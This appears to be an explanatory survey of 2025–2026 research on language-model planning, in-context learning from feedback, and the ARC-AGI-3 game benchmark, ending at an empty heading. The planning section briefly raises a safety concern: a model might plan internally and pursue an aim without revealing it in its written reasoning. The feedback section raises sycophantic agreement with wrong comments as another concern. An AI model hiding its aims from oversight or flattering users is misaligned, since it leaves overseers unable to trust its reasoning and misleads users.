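Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. When the correct article was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the middle two sometimes wrote "an", and the largest wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. The smaller models often predicted the coming word but did not choose the article to match it. In a similar test, some wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

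Features for words like "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. When the researchers switched these features off, models that had correctly chosen "an" did worse. When they made the features five times as strong, models that had wrongly written "a" did much better. Neither change made much difference when "a" was correct, probably because a model can write "a" by default. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held the network's other features fixed, so the "accountant" features worked partly through other features that select the article, as we would expect if the model were working backwards from the noun.

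Models also chose the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less plausible as a single unit than a familiar phrase like "an accountant". Hanna and Ameisen use this result to answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Even so, the model had to look only one word ahead.

Couplets require more planning, and even the largest of the five models seldom planned far ahead. It began the second line with little sign of a plan. As the line neared its end, features that detect this caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line.

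When the researchers changed the features for that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. The effect is fairly strong, since the largest model normally rhymed only about 60% of its couplets. Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so there was no strong evidence of backward planning. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did seem to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", just before the end.

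### Why two studies of the same models disagree

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *What's the Plan?*. They found signs of planning in all 23 open models they tested, including some with only 1 billion weights, and called planning a universal mechanism. Four months later, Ma and Rui tested 14 models, many of them the same, and reported that only Google's Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break.

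Much of the difference comes from where each team intervened. Maar and colleagues used steering, which adds to the model's internal state instead of replacing it. They calculated the average state for lines ending in one sound, such as "-ing", and for lines ending in another, such as "-ight", then added the difference between the two averages while the model read a new line. They tried this at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and used whichever worked better for each model. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

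The patching results therefore agree with the steering results. The table shows how often a model switched to the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced its state at one position in every layer. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
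| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could decode the rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B made almost no use of the information there. In Gemma-3-27B, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, and the line break took over at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer of information from the last word to the line break. The percentages are rough because each comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be sampling error.

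The two studies also differ over what counts as planning. Even a model that improvises will attend to "fright" when it produces a rhyme, so changing its state at that word will change the rhyme. Successful steering at the last word is therefore weak evidence of forward planning, and that is the only position where steering worked well in most of the 23 models.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence of backward planning. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the model for a new last word. For example, one line that had ended in "trick" became "And stood for years, enduring every". Without the first line, the model had no reason to rhyme, so the original rhyme sound should return more often than chance only if the earlier words in the second line were leading towards it. The sound returned more often than chance in every model.

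A model could pass this test by preparing only the last two or three words. Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme in Gemma-2-9B to two attention heads, which usually affected the wording only towards the end of the line. This resembles the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found, and the smallest models may prepare only those last few words.

Their results on "a" and "an" differ for similar reasons. Maar and colleagues found that steering a model towards a different answer shifted its choice of article in all 23 models, whereas the smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's test. But Maar and colleagues chose easy questions and included a solved example with "an" in the prompt. They also measured whether the proportions of "a" and "an" shifted in the right direction, which can happen even if the model still often chooses the wrong article.

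Even in Gemma-3-27B, both the line break and the last word matter. When Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to one of the two, the model still planned fairly well. It failed only when they blocked both.

### A closer look at the smallest models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In the largest, Gemma-2-2B, he replaced the entire state at the line break with the state from a poem that was identical except for its rhyme. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two states did differ, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

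Jacopin also injected features for particular words, as Anthropic had done. When he injected "around" at the line break, Gemma-2-2B made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ended in the poem's original rhyme, so the effect of the injection didn't last to the end of the line.

This also made the results easy to misread. The number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, but the apparent gain came from lines that repeated "around" or happened to rhyme with it. When Jacopin left out lines that contained the injected word, the number fell from 17 to 0.

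He doesn't think this refutes the Claude result, since his models were far smaller and he had to find the features by a different method. More likely, planning a rhyme at the line break requires a more capable model.

### Plans that change along the way

A model might also form a plan and then abandon it. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, think this happens because prompts written by people differ from the text that models produce. They describe the model's plan with Bayes' rule:

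P(response | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | response) × P(response)

The last term represents the model's general expectations about responses of this kind, and the one before it how well a response fits this prompt. An unfamiliar prompt fits many responses about equally well, so at first the general expectations dominate and can mislead the model. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar and the plan should stabilize.

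In their first experiment, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B guess the heights of 60 random British adults in a row, starting from each of 69 values. They then tried to predict later guesses from the model's internal state. The predictions quickly got worse the further ahead they looked. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

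This fits the theory, but the researchers only read the internal states and didn't change them, so Hanna and Ameisen's objection about counting in twos also applies here. The models always chose the most probable token, which often makes text repetitive, and a repetitive list is easier to predict even if the model has no plan. Yan and colleagues asked for independent guesses to reduce this problem, but a model can fail to follow such a request.

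The second experiment had a correct answer to compare with. The models were given 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. They tended to drift towards negative numbers at first before correcting. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When it continued a list of its own earlier numbers, its first number averaged 9.4.

But the improvement wasn't consistent. When the true mean was −30, Llama's first number was slightly further off after its own text, and for Qwen none of the seven differences was statistically significant. Yan and colleagues also say they don't know whether ordinary writing shows the same pattern. It's reasonable to hypothesize that plans shift and then settle, but so far the evidence comes from lists of numbers.

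In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal state during its chain of thought. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-weight model they had trained on the tasks. One task was to say whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, after which the probe was right more than 90% of the time.

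A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the model could store it in a form the probe can't detect. But the models did little better than chance at this task when they had to answer immediately, so they probably hadn't computed the answer in advance. On easier questions, the probe often detected a rough answer early on. This may explain why the models that Datta and colleagues interrupted had often settled on an answer before reasoning about a multiple-choice question, but seldom before reasoning about mathematics.

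How far ahead a model looks may also depend on what the task rewards. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the internal state mostly carried information about the next few tokens when the model followed an artificial grammar, but about later ones when it had to find a path.

### What the small models say about large ones

The largest open model in these experiments had 70 billion weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model even in 2024, so today's leading models may plan further ahead. Within the Qwen3 family, both forward and backward planning generally improved with size, and probes found more rhyme information in larger models. But size isn't the only factor, because Gemma-2-9B used the line break and the much larger Llama-3-70B didn't. Researchers therefore can't extend the trend from small models to predict how a much larger one plans.

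Training may matter as much as size. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still sees the correct "an" in the human text and continues from there, so it is penalized little for poor planning. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this may put more pressure on models to plan. If they are right, leading reasoning models, which have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, may plan more than these experiments would lead us to expect.

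Anthropic has begun to study its own larger models. Its researchers reported in July 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has something like a shared internal workspace (study announced in *A global workspace in language models*, Anthropic, 2026). In a commentary on the study, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that such a workspace emerges in training because it is useful for flexible planning. That makes hidden planning in larger models more plausible, but it is weaker evidence than finding a plan inside a model and changing it.

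Hanna and Ameisen think the question also matters for safety, because a model that planned internally could pursue an aim without revealing it in its written reasoning. They saw little complex planning in Qwen3. In the rhyme experiments, the longest internal plan that researchers have shown to affect a model's writing covered one line of verse, whereas GPT-5 could write out plans of over a thousand steps.

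## Do models learn from feedback during a conversation?

A model may do better on its next attempt at a plan or proof after someone points out a mistake. The improvement may come from in-context learning, but it can also have other causes.

Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 3 March to 17 May. The model answers 74 because it has given March only 30 days. The right answer is 75. Several things could happen next:

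- The user repeats the question, and this time the model happens to get it right.
- The user asks the model to check its work, and it finds the mistake without any new information.
- The user says that March has 31 days, and the model uses this external feedback to correct its answer.
- The model also gets a later question about March right, without a reminder.

A model's answer can improve on a retry by chance, without the model having learned anything. Even when the model uses a comment to correct its answer, it may not apply that comment to the next problem.

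### What repeated attempts achieve

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), without learning anything. So if researchers give a model four rounds of comments and it solves 83% of the problems, they can't tell whether the comments helped unless they also give it five attempts without comments.

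The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes all the problems are equally hard. A model that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest also has an accuracy of 30%, but it gains nothing from more attempts. Attempts in the same conversation also aren't independent, since the model can read its earlier ones. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), this pushes small models towards repeating an action that just failed. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of retries instead of calculating it.

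### Correcting oneself

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it several times. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, the model also receives feedback on how well it did, such as a test result. It then writes a note about what went wrong, and the note stays in the prompt for the next attempt.

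Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not yet reliably correct their own reasoning without outside help. Their conclusion fits the graph-colouring experiment by Kambhampati's group, in which GPT-4 passed over correct solutions when it criticised its own work.

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured how much models gain from retries alone. They used thirteen open models with 1 billion to 120 billion weights, each acting as both student and teacher. A student had up to ten attempts at a problem, and a program stopped it as soon as it was right. Between attempts it received no comments, its own comments, or comments from another model. The table shows the students' average gain in percentage points from the first attempt to the tenth.

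| Task | No comments | Own comments | Best teacher's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming contests | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retries alone gave students about half the gain they made with the best teacher. Comments the students wrote themselves added only 4 points in mathematics and 1.5 on the language puzzles. They added about 6 points on the other two tasks, where the model that wrote the comments also saw an automatic report of what had failed. So the models still gained little from self-criticism without new information.

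Comments from a good teacher clearly helped, although the last column slightly overstates the benefit because the researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. The teachers in this comparison didn't have the answers, so they had to find the mistakes themselves.

The choice of student explained 77–97% of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher explained only 1–12%. Some of the variation between students must reflect general ability, since the largest student was over a hundred times the size of the smallest. But using comments also seems to be a separate skill. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Google's much smaller Gemma4-31B on three of the four tasks, yet Gemma usually gained far more from comments and finished ahead.

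### A teacher who knows the answer

A model may fail to improve because the feedback is poor, so Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models nearly ideal feedback. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a full solution if one was available, and explained the mistake. Software masked the final answer if the explanation gave it away. The model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

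The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They compared each model's accuracy with a target, the accuracy of an ideal model that makes full use of the feedback. The target is below 100% where the feedback was faulty.

The models typically improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition math problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points short, or roughly five to seven problems. On graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8 points.

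The feedback did help, however. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% of the AIME problems with detailed comments, but only about 47% when it was told just that its answer was wrong. The second condition is close to a plain retry, so the content of the comments accounted for about eight of the 30 problems.

The multiple-choice questions gave the clearest sign that models resist feedback. With four options, a model that rules out each wrong answer must find the right one by its fourth attempt, but the models often returned to the same one or two options. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved on four of the test sets. It attributed at least 63% of these failures on every set, and all of them on AIME, to the model failing to use clear and accurate feedback. Human checkers agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample.

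Jiang and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations:

- Confidence: models that had given their first answers higher probabilities were neither more nor less likely to correct them.
- Familiarity: models did not consistently resist feedback more on questions about well-known people and things, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages.
- Length: problems that required more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
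- The questions themselves: different models got stuck on different questions.

These checks don't rule out every version of each explanation. For example, the probability of a model's words may be a poor measure of how firmly it holds to an answer. The researchers say they still don't know the cause.

Repeated answers are probably part of the problem. When the researchers made the models' answers more random with each round, accuracy hardly improved. It rose more when they also had the models generate 25 answers and discarded any already tried. But accuracy still fell short of the target, so the models had other difficulties too.

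### Learning from scores

A score contains less information than a comment, because it shows how well the model did but not why. Psychologists use "bandit" tasks, named after slot machines, to study how people learn from scores. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 one of these tasks as text. Each game had two slot machines with different average payouts. GPT-3 saw the results of four plays that the experimenters had chosen, then chose a machine itself, either once or six times.

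The games were newly generated, so GPT-3 could beat chance only by using the payouts in its prompt. It did better than people overall, with a mean regret of 2.72 compared with 3.24 for people. Regret is the difference between the average payout of the better machine and that of the machine chosen.

GPT-3 was ahead at the first free choice of the longer games, but people improved more over the remaining choices and caught up. People who have six choices left tend to try the machine they know less about, because they can use what they find out. This probably explains part of their worse start. GPT-3 learned from the payouts it saw but showed no such tendency to explore.

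Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, reported much larger gains from score feedback on harder tasks. Their method adds every past answer and its score to the prompt. In one version, the researchers alternately instruct the model to try something completely different and to give an answer that will score higher than the earlier ones. They call this in-context reinforcement learning, because the model seems to learn from the rewards in its prompt.

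One of their tests was the Game of 24, which is like Countdown but always has four numbers and a target of 24. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of 100 problems in a single attempt. After 50 attempts with the alternating instructions, it had solved 90%, compared with 47% for Self-Refine and 44% for Reflexion.

GPT-4.1 itself gave the scores in this test, judging after each step whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. It therefore corrected itself without new outside information, which seems to contradict the 2023 finding. The difference may be due to the task. Checking whether the last two numbers can make 24 is easy, so GPT-4.1 could probably judge its own steps better than GPT-4 could judge a colouring.

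To control for repeated sampling, Song and colleagues let GPT-4.1 make independent attempts and had a program pick out any correct answer. This solved 49% of the problems. If every problem had the same 6% chance of being solved on each attempt, 50 attempts would have solved 95% of them. The model must therefore have had almost no chance on many of the problems, and seeing its earlier attempts helped it solve most of these.

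But the earlier attempts might have helped even without scores, by showing the model what it had already tried. The model did much worse in another run, where the researchers left out the scores and only asked for a different answer each time. It also did worse when they set every score to zero. These results suggest that the scores mattered, but they don't isolate the effect, because the run without scores also lacked the instruction to improve on earlier answers, and the scores of zero marked every answer as bad.

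In a further test, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers were published after its training, so it could not have known the abstracts. Its score was the share of the real abstract's wording that it reproduced. Over 200 rounds, the score rose to 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. Some of the gain may have come from length, since longer abstracts tend to score higher on this measure. Even so, the model may have learned from its scores to write more.

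The evidence from competition mathematics is weaker because Song and colleagues didn't compare their method with independent attempts on those problems. Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% of the AIME problems with their method and 43.3% with Self-Refine, a difference of one problem.

### When the scores are wrong

If a model learns from scores, false scores should mislead it. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming problems and simulated science experiments. Qwen-3.5-9B did better when the prompt included its earlier attempts and their scores than when it made each attempt independently, much as Song and colleagues had found. But it improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, replaced them with random ones or removed them.

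They then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at programming problems and changed only the scores. The true scores led to better results than independent attempts, and better results than both random and reversed scores, in just 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem.

The models seemed to be imitating their earlier attempts. When Qwen's prompt included ten earlier programs without scores, 34% of its new programs matched one of them, compared with 16% when the prompt included none. Labelling every earlier program a failure reduced the share only to about 27%, and telling the model to try a different direction left it at about 30%. A program's position in the list mattered more than its score. Moving the best program to the end raised the share of new programs that copied it exactly from 3% to 13%.

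More surprisingly, shuffling the middle parts of the earlier attempts did not hurt performance. Attempts at a different problem were much less useful. The model therefore seems to have picked up which elements suited the problem without following how each attempt had worked. This looks more like imitation, as the surface view describes it, than learning from success and failure.

However, Kwon and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, and a stronger model may make better use of scores. Their programming tests also gave one score for a whole program, while the Game of 24 gave a score for each step, which can show where an attempt went wrong. The models did respond to the scores. True scores made Qwen slightly more likely to copy its best program and less likely to copy its worst. Song and colleagues also found that 29% of the attention heads they examined in Qwen3-32B responded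 to the scores, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

Both studies found that past attempts can help more than independent sampling does, but they disagree about why. A model that improves when it is given scores hasn't necessarily learned from them.

### Training models to use comments

By February 2026 there was evidence that stronger models also had trouble using written feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher could help because it also saw the solution or the results of running the student's program. It gave the answer away in only about 0.3% of cases. GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models improved over several rounds of feedback on difficult mathematics, programming and puzzles, but still failed many problems. GPT-5 improved more than Gemini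 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics test where their initial scores were almost the same.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved an equation incorrectly. The teacher identified the step that had probably gone wrong. The model replied, "I think I should stick with my answer", and repeated it. After another comment, it gave the same answer again without any reasoning.

They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with reinforcement learning on conversations about mathematics. It earned a reward for reaching the right answer before the conversation ended, so making good use of comments could help it. Afterwards, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a separate set of hard mathematics problems. The table shows its accuracy on other subjects with a teacher's help, compared with a version trained to solve mathematics problems in a single answer.

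| Task | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Programming contests | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Language puzzles | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

All three versions could retry, so retries alone don't explain the difference. Most of the average gain came from the language puzzles, and the effect on programming was modest. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, also found transfer from mathematics to programming, and from programming to mathematics.

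Some of the skill carried over to tasks without a teacher. The ten tasks tested included games, mazes and film recommendations, and the model trained on conversations did better than both other versions on seven of them. Its success rate in mazes rose from 75% to 87.5%, but its score for editing code fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

It is unclear whether the model learned to understand comments better or just to stop repeating itself, since more varied answers would help even if the comments were useless. Giving the trained model the same number of retries without comments, as Cupiał and colleagues did with other models, would help separate these two effects.

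The need for this extra training suggests that imitating human text had given the models only a weak ability to use comments. It doesn't show that they lacked the ability, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. The usual training, which mostly rewards a good single answer, may be partly responsible for the weakness. Cook and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it can make models worse at using feedback.

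People also need practice at learning from feedback. Cook and colleagues took their idea from research on children, who gradually learn how to learn from others. The transfer between subjects also counts against the view that the model only imitates surface patterns, because a model that had only memorised how conversations about mathematics go should not have improved on language puzzles.

A model that accepts comments more readily may also accept wrong ones. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The teachers in that training had access to the solution, but a user may be mistaken, so a good learner should sometimes stick with its answer.

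### Comments from real users

Ordinary users seldom know the full solution, and their comments are often vague. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether such comments help. They took 1,000 examples from real conversations and asked models to improve the criticised answers, with and without seeing the user's comment. They left out matters of taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

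The larger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it was given the comment and 70% when it wasn't. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% of cases with the comment and 26% without it. The version without the comment is a good baseline because it shows how often the model would have fixed the problem anyway.

These percentages are uncertain because another AI model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed poorly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, in a second experiment, where the researchers knew what needed fixing because they had deliberately put errors into good answers. Comments helped there too, raising the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini and from 42.7% to 77.9%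 for Qwen.

So models can use comments, and the weaker model benefited more. But this test is easier than Jiang and colleagues' mathematics problems. A user who says that a command will delete every account, when it should delete only the inactive ones, has already identified both the error and the correct behavior. The model only has to find the line and change it.

The study also found a reason earlier research may have underestimated the value of comments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked an AI judge to choose between the two revisions without telling it about the complaint. On the real conversations, the judge usually preferred the revision written without the comment. Even when only the revision written with the comment had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The first judge's poor agreement with people makes these figures uncertain too,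 but the second judge also made many such mistakes on the answers with deliberate errors.

### Keeping the lesson

A model that corrects a mistake on one problem after feedback may repeat it on the next, especially in a new conversation, where the prompt no longer includes the correction unless software has saved it. Klissarov and colleagues say their method improves short-term adaptation but doesn't turn it into lasting knowledge.

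One solution is to save notes, as Reflexion does between attempts at the same problem. Notes may also work better than a record of the attempts themselves. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the earlier programs with written summaries of what had gone wrong, the share of new programs that matched an earlier one fell to about 12%, though less copying doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

Several new benchmarks test whether such lessons carry over from one task to another. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. A system must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

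These low scores don't measure how much the systems learned along the way. A system can fail the fifth level because it has forgotten what happened earlier or because the level is hard, and a very capable one could pass without remembering anything. As with retries, researchers need a baseline, here the same system starting the level without its earlier experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) comes closer to this by measuring how an AI agent's starting point, the ideas it explores and its final result on a machine-learning project depend on what it kept from earlier projects. In all these tests, the system starts with a description of the task, whereas in an unfamiliar game it may have to discover even the goal by acting.

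## Can models learn an unfamiliar game by playing it?

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. A model has only the results of its own moves to learn from, without the stated rules and goal of a formal planning problem or a teacher's comments on its mistakes. It has to reason, plan and learn from feedback all at once.

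### A game without rules

ARC Prize describes the format in its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which a language model receives as text. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise explains only how to submit a move. The designers left words, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games, so players have to rely on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide.

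Each game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. In the public game ka59, for example, the player has to notice two characters and two target outlines, then discover how to switch characters. Level 1 takes only a short series of moves, so a player can win it with a mistaken idea of the controls. Level 2 also requires pushing things and matching shapes, and a player who has misunderstood the controls gets stuck.

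Claude Opus 4.7 got stuck in this way, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May. It won level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. In level 2 it decided to click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered. Many people also found the game hard. Of ten testers, three finished all seven levels, two won only the first and three won none.

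### Efficiency, squared

A model's score depends on how many actions it uses. For each level it completes,

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model uses 100, its score is (10/100)², or 1%.

| Actions used when the baseline is 10 | Level score |
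|---|---|
| 8 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The last row only illustrates the formula, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. In the official tests, a completed level therefore earns at least 4%, and an unfinished one earns nothing.

Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first. The weights of ka59's seven levels add up to 28, so playing the first level at the human baseline is worth 1/28 of the game's score, or 3.6%. Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on ka59. A game's score is capped at the weighted share of its levels that the model completed, and the total score is the average over all the games.

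ARC Prize squares the efficiency to penalise models that try every possible move. Without squaring, a model that used twice as many actions as a person would still get 50%, which ARC Prize thinks would make mediocre play look too good. But squaring also makes the scores easy to misread. A model that completed every level of every game in twice the human number of actions would score 25%, and someone who saw only the score might think it had failed most of the games. A model that won only the first level of every six-level game, in three times the human number of actions, would score about 0.5%.

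### What "human" means in the comparison

People solved all 135 games, but ARC Prize had selected the games for this. It tried out 414 candidates and considered only those that at least two testers, usually out of about ten, had completed on their first attempt. The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. So the claim that people can solve 100% of the games refers to the testers as a group, and a typical tester failed more often than not.

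At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautioned that the scores for people and models were not on the same scale, because the 100% for people meant that someone had finished each game, while the models' scores measured efficiency against a very good player.

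ARC Prize changed two scoring rules in April. It had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the lowest number of actions, however well the player did afterwards, so luck could decide the score when the baseline was that demanding. The baseline for each level is now the median player's number of actions. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who beats the baseline on most levels can make up for a poor score on another. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

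The new baseline is fairer but still demanding, because the median includes only people who completed the level. Very few people may complete the last levels of a hard game. For example, only two of twelve testers finished the public game sp80.

### Why early models failed

No leading model reached 1% at launch, and in May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays from these two models and found three common problems, including winning a level without understanding it, as Opus 4.7 did in the game ka59. Another was noticing what a key did but not what it was for. In a painting game, for example, Opus saw within six moves that one key turned a container and another applied paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

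The third problem was mistaking a new game for a familiar one, which is the kind of error the surface view predicts. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted moves as a result.

In July OpenAI offered a different explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness, the software that connects a model to the game, kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise long histories instead of cutting them off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

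Some of the apparent failure to learn was therefore memory loss caused by the test. Human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet had argued at launch that a generally intelligent system should need no special help, but he accepted that companies could use different settings for their models "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder.

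### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of official result, one from its standard harness and one from the provider adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes, while the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, compares the two on the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games used to test commercial models. The table gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort and the total costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

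| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

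With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning switched off. At that setting, it should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably came mostly from keeping a better record of the game.

A score of 99.9% implies that Astra completed every level, because missing only the last level of one six-level game would have lowered its total by about half a point. At maximum effort with the adapter, it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even models that won would need many more actions than people, and says brute-force methods still do.

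Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but the score doesn't account for the cost of computing. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Astra's notes, written in a compact shorthand it invented for objects, positions and rules, suggest how it did this. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of coloured parts in a particular order. These notes probably affected its moves, although written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer. In the standard harness, Astra lost its private reasoning after each move, so it had to write a plan down or work it out again.

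ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. Another program checked Astra's predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

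In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objected to crediting the model with the 99.9%. The harness did raise the score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But the adapter contained no strategies for the games and mainly let Astra use its own earlier work, so the objection applies better to systems that add tools or a method of play.

### Scores at the end of 2026

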